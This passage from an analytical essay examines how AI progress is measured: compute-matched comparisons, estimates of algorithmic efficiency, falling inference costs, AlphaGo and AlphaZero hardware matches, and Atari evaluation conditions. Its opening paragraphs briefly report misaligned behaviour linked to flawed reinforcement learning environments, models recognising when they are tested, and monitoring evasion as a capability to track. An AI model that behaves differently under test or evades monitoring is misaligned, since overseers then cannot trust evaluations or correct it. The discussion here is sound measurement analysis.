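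Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond. They could avoid the limit and give up almost nothing by changing their training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's larger models also showed less misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. IT之家 reports Kaplan's caveat that the lower scores are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

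Kaplan would track several things alongside loss: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This small profile would be harder to game than loss alone, because a developer who made the loss look worse would still have a model with a high index value. But a limit on the index would give developers a reason to keep benchmark scores down, whereas they now have reasons to push them up. Making a model fail a test is much easier than making it pass one, and most known corrections deal with inflated scores.

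## Matching compute by holding performance fixed

Capability indices have no natural unit, whereas compute is counted in operations. One can therefore measure progress by how much less compute a new system needs to match an older system's score, rather than by how much higher it scores.

### Two ways to compare

If two systems used different amounts of compute, researchers can either fix the compute and compare scores, or fix the score and compare compute. Suppose a new training method adds 0.3 units of capability at any given amount of training compute, and that the old method would need six times the compute to make the same gain. On three benchmarks that follow the logistic curve, the results might look like this:

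| Benchmark | Slope | Old method | New method, same compute | Gain in points | Extra compute the old method needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50% | 82% | 32 | 6× |
| B | 2 | 50% | 65% | 15 | 6× |
| C | 2 | 95% | 97% | 2 | 6× |

The compute ratio is the same on every benchmark because, in this model, two systems of equal capability score the same as each other on any benchmark. Rescaling capability, for example from C to e^C, doesn't change the ratio either. The gain in points does vary, depending on the benchmark's slope and how close the old method was to the ceiling.

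Compute ratios vary between benchmarks, since a new method may help more with mathematics than with vision. But the unit is the same everywhere, so a sixfold reduction in compute for mathematics can be compared with a twofold reduction for vision. Score gains can't be compared this way, because 32 points on one test and 2 on another could be the same improvement.

The compute ratio can be calculated only if both systems reach the score, so it is undefined when a system does something no earlier system could do. Extending the old method's curve to the new score assumes that more compute would eventually have got it there. Fixed-score comparisons therefore measure how much compute developers need to repeat an achievement, and they are much less useful for predicting when someone will manage a new one.

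The usual calculation also counts only the final training run. Suppose a run used to take 6 units of compute, and a developer spends 10 units on experiments to find a method that takes 1. Measured efficiency has improved sixfold, but the developer has used 11 units instead of 6. The totals are equal only after a second model, when both methods have used 12 units. Outsiders rarely know how much compute goes into research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track.

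Counting operations misses some improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions Flash Attention, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. An operation count also doesn't measure how much experience an agent needs, which is the main concern in much of the work on Atari.

### Early estimates

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked for this kind of progress in logic problems (Boolean satisfiability), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, mathematical optimisation and machine learning. She collected competition results, records and published comparisons, and tried to separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of faster hardware. She estimated that overall, algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware.

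The rates varied a lot. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem, had roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. In competitions for solving logic problems, performance had improved by only 5–15% a year. Grace warned that some of the fastest-improving areas had drawn attention because of their rapid progress, so her sample probably overstates typical progress.

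Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the fixed-score method to neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and calculated how much training compute later networks needed to reach it. Gundlach and colleagues report that this requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which is about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 15 to 16 months. AlexNet's accuracy was far below the record by 2019, so this rate describes how fast the compute needed to match an old result fell.

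*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, used published results from hundreds of models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. Models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute, so the two contributions are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later argument that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

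### An estimate from the capability scale

Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide a fixed score for long. Ho and colleagues used their capability scale instead, with the equation

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The parameter k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Rearranging gives the compute needed for a given capability:

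F = exp((C − b)/k)

If b rises by Δb and C stays the same, F falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, k was estimated within families of models that share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 · ln 10, or about 0.39, units of capability.

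With k fixed, every other model's b is its capability minus 0.168 · ln F. Ho and colleagues calculated this for the models that were the most capable at their release. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, because the compute for the final run understates what went into them. Among the rest, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of

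exp(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 5.9

or about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations this year takes 1.7 × 10^24 next year and 2.9 × 10^23 the year after. Alternatively, a developer who never increased training compute would still gain 0.3 units a year, a bit over a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The plausible range is enormous, from no improvement at all to 50-fold a year. Most of this comes from k, as the results for each family show:

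| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20× (7–50) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It reduces the share of the observed improvement attributed to compute, which increases Δb, and dividing Δb by a smaller k increases exp(Δb/k) further.

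The range of 1 to 50 runs from the bottom of the Llama 2 interval to the top of the Llama 3.1 interval, so it isn't a 95% interval. The individual intervals come from the scatter of b around its trend. They don't appear to include the uncertainty in each family's k, although four models are very few for estimating a slope. The central figure also depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging the three values of k first gives sixfold, while averaging the three yearly factors would give about tenfold.

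Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which is well above earlier estimates, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of those with the highest capability, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

Whatever the right k is, b includes everything that training compute doesn't explain, and people wouldn't usually call all of that better algorithms. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that newer models' advantage over older ones on MMLU and GSM8K at equal compute largely disappeared once the older models had the same preparation for the test. In this equation, such preparation would count as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

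### Whether gains are equal at every scale

The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. If a method raises k, its advantage grows with compute. Suppose an old method has a k of 0.15 and a new one has 0.18, and the two perform equally at 10^21 operations. The old method needs 2.5 times as much compute to match what the new method does with 10^23 operations, and 6.3 times as much to match what it does with 10^25.

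Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't have enough data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues studied it by training small language models and measuring how much compute each design needed to reach a given loss.

In one set of experiments, researchers started with a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and changed one component at a time to an older version. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the leading earlier design, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

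They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The lower the target loss, the more compute the LSTM needed relative to the Transformer. It needed 7.9 times as much at one target and 29 times as much at a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute in use in 2017, the factor was about 77. In contrast, a modern Transformer and one with 2017-style components improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the many small changes since 2017 seem to save a similar proportion of compute at any scale.

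Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how compute is split between model size and training text. An influential 2020 rule favoured larger models, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, named after a DeepMind model, increases both in equal proportion. The older rule was almost as efficient at small scales, but the gap grew with compute.

At the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in these calculations, the estimated gains over the LSTM were:

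| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| New rule for dividing compute | 3.7× |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The switch to Transformers and the new rule account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total may be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. A small research group and a leading company could therefore have had very different rates of algorithmic progress over the same years.

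If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to F^0.35, where F is training compute. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage grows about 64% a year (4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.64), even if nobody invents anything. This is close to the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculate, measured against LSTMs, for a series of ever-larger "mixture of experts" Transformers, where only part of the model works on each token. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so the rate of progress is zero.

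This is a serious problem for forecasts based on "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If part of the growth in efficiency comes from growth in compute, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow but keeps the old rate of algorithmic progress will be too optimistic. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses effective compute and lists as a limitation that it does not capture differences between scales.

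Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews an earlier forecast of this kind, made by Ajeya Cotra in 2020. Her forecast combined growing compute with steady algorithmic progress, and its central date for artificial general intelligence was in the 2050s, about twenty years too late according to the essay. Any such forecast is very sensitive to the assumed rate. Over ten years, 2.5-fold a year compounds to about 10,000-fold, and sixfold a year to about 60 million-fold.

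The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the totals for 2023 are extrapolations that could change considerably if the LSTM's scaling were slightly different. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The study covers innovations only through 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

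Still, the evidence is good enough to reject the general rule that gains are equal at every scale. It is less clear how much this affects the sixfold estimate. That estimate mostly concerns recent models that were already Transformers, so the largest scale-dependent change, the switch to Transformers, came before the period it covers. Reinforcement learning could be another such change, but we can't determine that from these experiments.

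### Training compute that outsiders have to estimate

Fixed-score comparisons also require knowing how much compute each model used, which companies usually keep secret. Costa's audit, for example, turned up few compute figures. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that outside estimates of training compute for Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations.

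ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports Anthropic's statement that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic clarified that this figure includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. ITHome also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms and said the company wants regulation to start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold it had earlier supported.

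Overestimating compute makes algorithms look worse than they are, because b is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute. If the estimates were too high by the same factor for every model, the trend in b would not change. But if they were accurate two years ago and are three times the true values now, b has risen by 0.168 · ln 3, or 0.18, more than estimated over the two years. Correcting for this adds 0.09 a year to the trend and raises an estimated sixfold yearly gain to tenfold.

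### One model, many scores

A trained model's score depends on how much compute users give it for each task. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. Tools such as a program for running code can also raise the score, and each use adds to the cost.

Another option is to let the model try several times. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on a benchmark, ten independent attempts would solve a task at least once with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. But if it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts still give 30%. Real models are somewhere in between. Someone also has to pick out the correct answer, which is easy if a program can check it and hard if the task is to write a good essay.

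Reasoning models made inference compute much more important. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning was worth about ten times the pretraining compute but substantially raised inference costs. The equation for capability includes only training compute, so it counts this gain as better algorithms. Part of the rise in b therefore came from extra inference compute, which users pay for with every question.

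Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Toby Ord, who argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by enabling them to make productive use of longer outputs. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. If he is right, much of the progress from reinforcement learning comes with an ongoing inference cost. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. The two positions are partly compatible, since each new level of capability could be expensive at first and become cheap soon afterwards.

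A good way to show all this is to plot each model's score against its cost. In this made-up example, two models each run at four budgets:

| Cost per question | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 40% | 50% |
| 1 cent | 50% | 65% |
| 10 cents | 60% | 75% |
| $1 | 75% | 80% |

At 1 cent per question, the new model leads by 15 points. It reaches scores of 50% and 75% at a tenth of the old model's cost. If a leaderboard lists the old model at $1 and the new one at 10 cents, both score 75% and there seems to have been no progress. If it lists the best score of each, the new model leads by only 5 points, because its curve flattens at high budgets and the old model's doesn't. A forecaster needs the whole curve, or at least a fixed budget, to tell these situations apart.

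Redwood Research analyzed how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete has been growing under different cost caps. The doubling time stayed at around three months even under the tightest cap, because enough recent models still qualified. However, AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so the measured costs may be too low for typical work.

Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, for example by training a smaller model for longer. Suppose one model costs $100 million to train and 10 cents per task, and an equally capable one costs $200 million to train and 5 cents per task. The first is more efficient by the usual measure, training compute, but the second is cheaper overall after 2 billion tasks.

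### The falling cost of a given score

In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how fast the cost of using AI falls at a fixed level of performance. The estimate, which Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is based on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. On average, the cost fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53^4) is left after a year, a fall of about 13-fold.

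Costs fell 7–10-fold a year on the game-based puzzles and 16–19-fold on mathematics. The decline slowed with time after AI first reached a score, from 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) initially to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

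In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond fell from about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. This 725-fold drop is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, far above the average.

The detailed data in Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), begin in 2023. Figures for earlier years are extrapolated from the later trend and outside research, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Developers may also tune cheap models for well-known tests, but the report's view, as described in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that this can't explain the whole decline in price. The Hindustan Times article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training leading language models has risen about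 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so reaching new levels of performance has become more expensive even as matching old ones has become cheaper.

The 13-fold figure can't be compared directly with the sixfold one for training because it measures dollars per question instead of operations per training run. It therefore also includes the effects of cheaper hardware, more efficient ways of running models, and changes in profit margins.

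Other estimates of the price trend differ widely. Earlier work by Epoch AI used the price per token, which misses changes in how many tokens a model needs to answer a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline and cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index.

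| Source | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Price per token at the level of a given older model | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a given score | 13× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given score | 5× to 10× |
| Zhu | Price per token, adjusted for quality | 2.1× |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | None |

Much of the disagreement is about which price to measure. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, so one cheap new release is enough to lower their figure. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many older, more expensive models still on sale. A buyer who always switches to the best deal will see a rate closer to Roodman and Bye's.

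Zhu's last figure is the result of reasoning models, which increased tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. If a token costs half as much but a task takes twice as many, the task costs the same. Roodman and Bye's cost per question includes the extra tokens. But they measure the cheapest way to answer exam questions and solve puzzles, so their rate may not apply to the longer tasks people increasingly use AI for.

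Zhu also recalculated the index without benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the yearly price change shifted by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73, because removing the benchmarks altered the distances between models on the capability scale. An index that adjusts prices for differences in quality depends on those distances, whereas a comparison at exactly the same capability wouldn't.

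## Matching tasks and compute between game-playing agents

In many famous comparisons of game-playing AI systems, the systems had different hardware or different amounts of time to choose moves, and some weren't playing quite the same game. This makes fair comparison harder than it seems, even though the rules of a game define the task and every game produces a result.

### How much of AlphaGo's strength was hardware

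In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap, winning all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui (Silver, 2016). AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. One neural network identified moves worth exploring, and another estimated which side was winning. With more processors, it could explore more continuations in the same time, so its strength depended heavily on inference compute.

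Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, looked at how its Elo rating varied with hardware. With 48 CPUs (ordinary processors) and one GPU (a graphics chip that also suits neural networks), AlphaGo had a rating of about 2200. With 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, its rating was well over 3000. Against an opponent rated d points lower, a player's expected score is

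1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 800 points means an expected score of 99%. Brundage describes this range as the difference between an amateur and a professional, and it came from hardware alone.

DeepMind's comparison with earlier Go programs was therefore uneven. The single-machine AlphaGo used 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, while Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, used slightly fewer CPUs and no GPUs. With only one GPU, AlphaGo would have been just a little stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen, and possibly no stronger than Zen's newest version. The best candidate for a fair match was Facebook's darkfmcts3, but it used 64 GPUs and only eight CPUs, and it was offline by then. Nobody played a match on equal hardware, but Brundage thinks, based on DeepMind's charts, that AlphaGo would probably have kept some of its lead, though much less than the headline comparison suggested.

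As in his earlier paper, he also wanted to adjust for data and effort. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games from an online Go server and had 15–20 people on the project, compared with one or two on Facebook's. Small teams with small computers had set the earlier trend in computer Go, so a jump above that trend could simply be the result of a larger team using a larger computer.

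This changes how we should judge old forecasts. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, a forecast Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, and a forecaster who updated the trend in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Brundage thinks AlphaGo may have come a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend. It is unclear whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

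DeepMind had measured how hardware affected AlphaGo's rating at two seconds per move. Brundage also extended that relationship to the equivalent of five minutes per move and forecast a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo beat Lee, but DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime, so the result doesn't show whether extra computing power alone would have been enough.

### What the self-play versions settled

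A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. They ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo, with five seconds per move. (A TPU is a Google chip for neural networks.)

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
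| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 4 TPUs | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without any search | | 3055 |

The two strongest programs used the least hardware, so extra hardware during play can't explain why they were better. Some of the reduction came from better chips. DeepMind (2017) puts the power rating of the hardware at over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan, about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and far less for the two later versions. It attributes the drop first to improved hardware and more recently to improved algorithms. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero are easier to compare because both ran on TPUs. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games with a twelfth as many chips.

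As the last row of the table shows, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,100 points without search. Even so, the network alone was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs. That gap gives the network an expected score of 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

Brundage had asked how much AlphaGo depended on human games. To find out, Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate human experts. The imitating network played better at first, but the self-taught version beat it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master used the same basic algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but added human data and hand-designed features. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, so human games were evidently not necessary for superhuman play.

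The paper also compares four network designs, all trained on the same set of games and combined with the same search. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and using one combined network instead of two separate ones added about 600 more. Because the data, search and thinking time were fixed, we can be fairly confident that the design caused the gains.

None of this matched training compute. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days, and the paper doesn't estimate how well the program's predecessors would have played with the same training compute. It is also hard to isolate how much DeepMind's team contributed. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. The reimplementation won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Other people could therefore make the method work once DeepMind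 had published it, but copying a method takes much less effort than finding it.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish, twice

AlphaZero extended the self-play approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, its opponent was Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported a first match. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a longer one under different conditions:

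| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of memory for stored positions | 44 CPU cores |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, with draws as half | 64% | 57% |
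| Implied Elo lead | 100 | 52 |

The last row uses the Elo formula, rearranged so that a score of s implies a lead of 400 · log₁₀(s/(1 − s)). AlphaZero's lead was about half as large in the second match. If the games were independent, the two scores are about 2.8 standard errors apart, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

The conditions of the first match may well have hurt Stockfish. It had exactly one minute for every move, so it couldn't save time on easy moves for hard ones. It also had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which it does to avoid analysing them again. At 70 million positions per second, it examined 4.2 billion in a minute, but even at 10 bytes per position, 1 GB holds only about 100 million. Still, we can't say how much either condition mattered, because DeepMind changed several things at once for the later match and also retrained AlphaZero.

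The extra matches in the 2018 paper are more persuasive than either headline score. AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves, and it won a match that started from the opening positions of the 2016 computer championship. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It's hard to find a single objection to the match conditions that would explain all of these wins.

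AlphaZero's reported training time can also be misleading. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, in games played at one second per move. But DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games, so those four hours amount to 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single chip, not counting the chips that trained the network.

### No neutral exchange rate between processors

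In the 2018 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, each program ran on the kind of hardware it was designed for. Stockfish had as many CPU cores as in the computer championship, and AlphaZero had the same number plus four TPUs. Any shared machine would have favoured one of them, because Stockfish couldn't use GPUs or TPUs and AlphaZero's design didn't suit CPUs.

The number of extra CPU cores that would have made up for the TPUs depends on the program. A TPU might, for example, run one program as fast as 100 CPU cores, run a second as fast as five, and be unable to run a third at all. Comparing TPUs with GPUs is easier, since both are good at running neural networks. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that a first-generation TPU ran networks about as fast as a particular Nvidia graphics card, but notes that the two designs are not directly comparable.

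Researchers can match some other quantity instead, but the choice can decide the result:

| Quantity to match | Problem |
|---|---|
| Thinking time | One machine may be much more powerful than the other |
| Positions examined | AlphaZero examined 60,000 per second and Stockfish 60 million, so AlphaZero would get about 1,000 times as long |
| Arithmetic operations | Each position takes AlphaZero far more arithmetic, so Stockfish would get much longer |
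| Electricity or money | Easy to interpret, but the answer changes with chip designs and prices |

For most forecasts, money or electricity is probably the best quantity to match, because a buyer cares what a given level of play costs, not how many positions the program examines. The 2018 paper also tested several budgets, reducing AlphaZero's thinking time while leaving Stockfish and its shogi counterpart, Elmo, with full time. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, AlphaZero still won 46% of games. A reader who thinks the TPUs gave AlphaZero a tenfold or hundredfold advantage can look up its result with a tenth or a hundredth of the time.

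### Ratings from separate pools

Elo ratings have no fixed ceiling, but their zero point is arbitrary, as on the capability scale. A program rated 3500 in chess and 5000 in Go is therefore not necessarily better at Go. Even within one game, ratings can't be compared between two groups of players who have never met, directly or through shared opponents, which is the missing-link problem with players in place of benchmarks.

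*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reproduces DeepMind's chart of AlphaZero's ratings in all three games and observes that its lead over the other program was larger in shogi than in chess. Comparing leads avoids the problem of the zero point, but it runs into another one. Strong chess players draw most of their games, and a draw pulls the score towards 50%. Silver and colleagues note that this compresses chess ratings compared with those in shogi and Go. We can see how much by calculating AlphaZero's lead with and without draws:

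| Match | Wins, draws, losses | Lead with draws as half | Lead without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2018 | 155, 839, 6 | 52 | 565 |
| Shogi, 2017 | 90, 2, 8 | 402 | 420 |

With draws, AlphaZero's lead is almost eight times as large in shogi. Without them, it is larger in chess. Neither calculation is wrong, so there is no good answer to the question of which opponent AlphaZero outclassed more. (The estimate for chess without draws also depends on just six losses.)

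A perfect record sets a lower limit on a player's rating lead but no upper limit. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against top professionals and lost none. A player with a 95.1% chance of winning each game has a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row, so Master's lead was probably at least 515 points. By the same calculation, AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win implies a lead of at least about 600 points over AlphaGo Lee, and ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record implies a lead of at least about 315 over its human opponents. To measure larger gaps, testers need players whose strength falls between the two sides'.

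A rating also depends on the time allowed per move. DeepMind used 0.4 seconds per move for AlphaGo Zero's learning curve, one second for AlphaZero's, and five seconds for the tournament between versions of AlphaGo. Combining these ratings in one chart would mix changes in skill with changes in thinking time.

### What has to match on Atari

Atari agents don't usually play each other, so researchers compare their game scores. The games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that lets agents play dozens of titles for the Atari 2600 console. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that hundreds of papers had used it under many different rules, often without saying so when comparing results. The main differences, including a few that Fan discusses, are these:

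| Condition | Versions in use | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 7, 26, 49, 57 or 60 | Some games are much harder for agents than others |
| Amount of training | Frames, decisions or whole games | One decision often covers four frames, and good agents survive longer, so they get more practice per game |
| End of a training game | Loss of one life, or game over | Stopping at each lost life gives the agent a hint about the rules |
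| Maximum length of a game | 5 minutes, 30 minutes or none | A longer game allows a higher score |
| Available actions | A reduced set, or all 18 | A reduced set removes useless moves in advance |
| Starting conditions | Always the same, after a random wait, or from a human's game | An agent that starts late in a game of Pong can't score the full 21 points |
| Randomness during play | None, or random repetition of actions | Without it, an agent can memorise a sequence of moves |
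| Tuning | The same settings for all games, or separate ones for each | Separate settings make an agent look more general than it is |
| Reported score | Best during training, or average at the end | The best score includes luck and hides later collapses |

Randomness can determine whether a test measures skill. Atari games have almost none, so the same moves from the same starting point always lead to the same result. To show what this allows, Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally tries a random change, but it doesn't learn to react to what is happening on the screen.

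They then introduced "sticky actions". At every step, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats its previous action. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action now has only a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of running exactly as planned. These are the average scores of the Brute and of DQN, the learning agent from DeepMind, after 50 million frames of training:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
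|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but far less than DQN on every game once they were added. DQN's own scores barely changed. Many papers instead start each game after a random wait, which is a weaker safeguard because the game is still predictable once it begins, so programs like the Brute continue to do well.

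Human-normalised scores, which set random play at 0 and a human player at 1, are also comparable only if everyone uses the same human reference. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) explains that the usual reference comes from professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours. The median human world record on this scale is 44, so an agent that scores 2 is typically less than a twentieth as far above random play as the record-holder.

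### Dorner's study of sample efficiency

Dorner's paper is the most thorough attempt to measure long-term progress on Atari while holding at least one factor fixed. It covers only 2015 to 2020, but it still shows how much a trend can depend on unmatched resources.

In 2015 DeepMind trained DQN on 200 million frames per game, or 38.6 days of continuous play (the paper misprints this as hours). By 2020 the most ambitious project used 90 billion frames, or 47.6 years of play. The number of frames grew 450-fold, doubling about every seven months. Developers managed this by running many copies of a game at once on better hardware. DQN trained for 9.5 days, whereas the 2019 agent MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours.

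The best median human-normalised score doubled about every 12 months when agents could use any number of training frames, but only every 23 months among agents that used 200 million. Dorner attributes about half of the progress to using more frames, and the rest to better algorithms and more computation per frame. Both trend lines are based on few data points, so this split is rough. Still, anyone who extended the unrestricted curve would have been assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that training data would keep doubling every seven months.

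To measure sample efficiency directly, Dorner used the fixed-score method from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, but counted frames instead of arithmetic operations. If an agent needs S frames to reach a given score, its sample efficiency is 1/S. He searched the literature for learning curves and read off the number of frames at which each one first reached an older agent's final score. He then fitted an exponential trend to the best result available at the date of each paper, including papers that set no record, so that long periods without progress would pull the trend down.

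The doubling time depended on which older agent supplied the target score:

| Target score | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Equivalent gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 10 months | 12× |
| DQN | 11 months | 10× |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months | 5× |
| C51 | 18 months | 4× |

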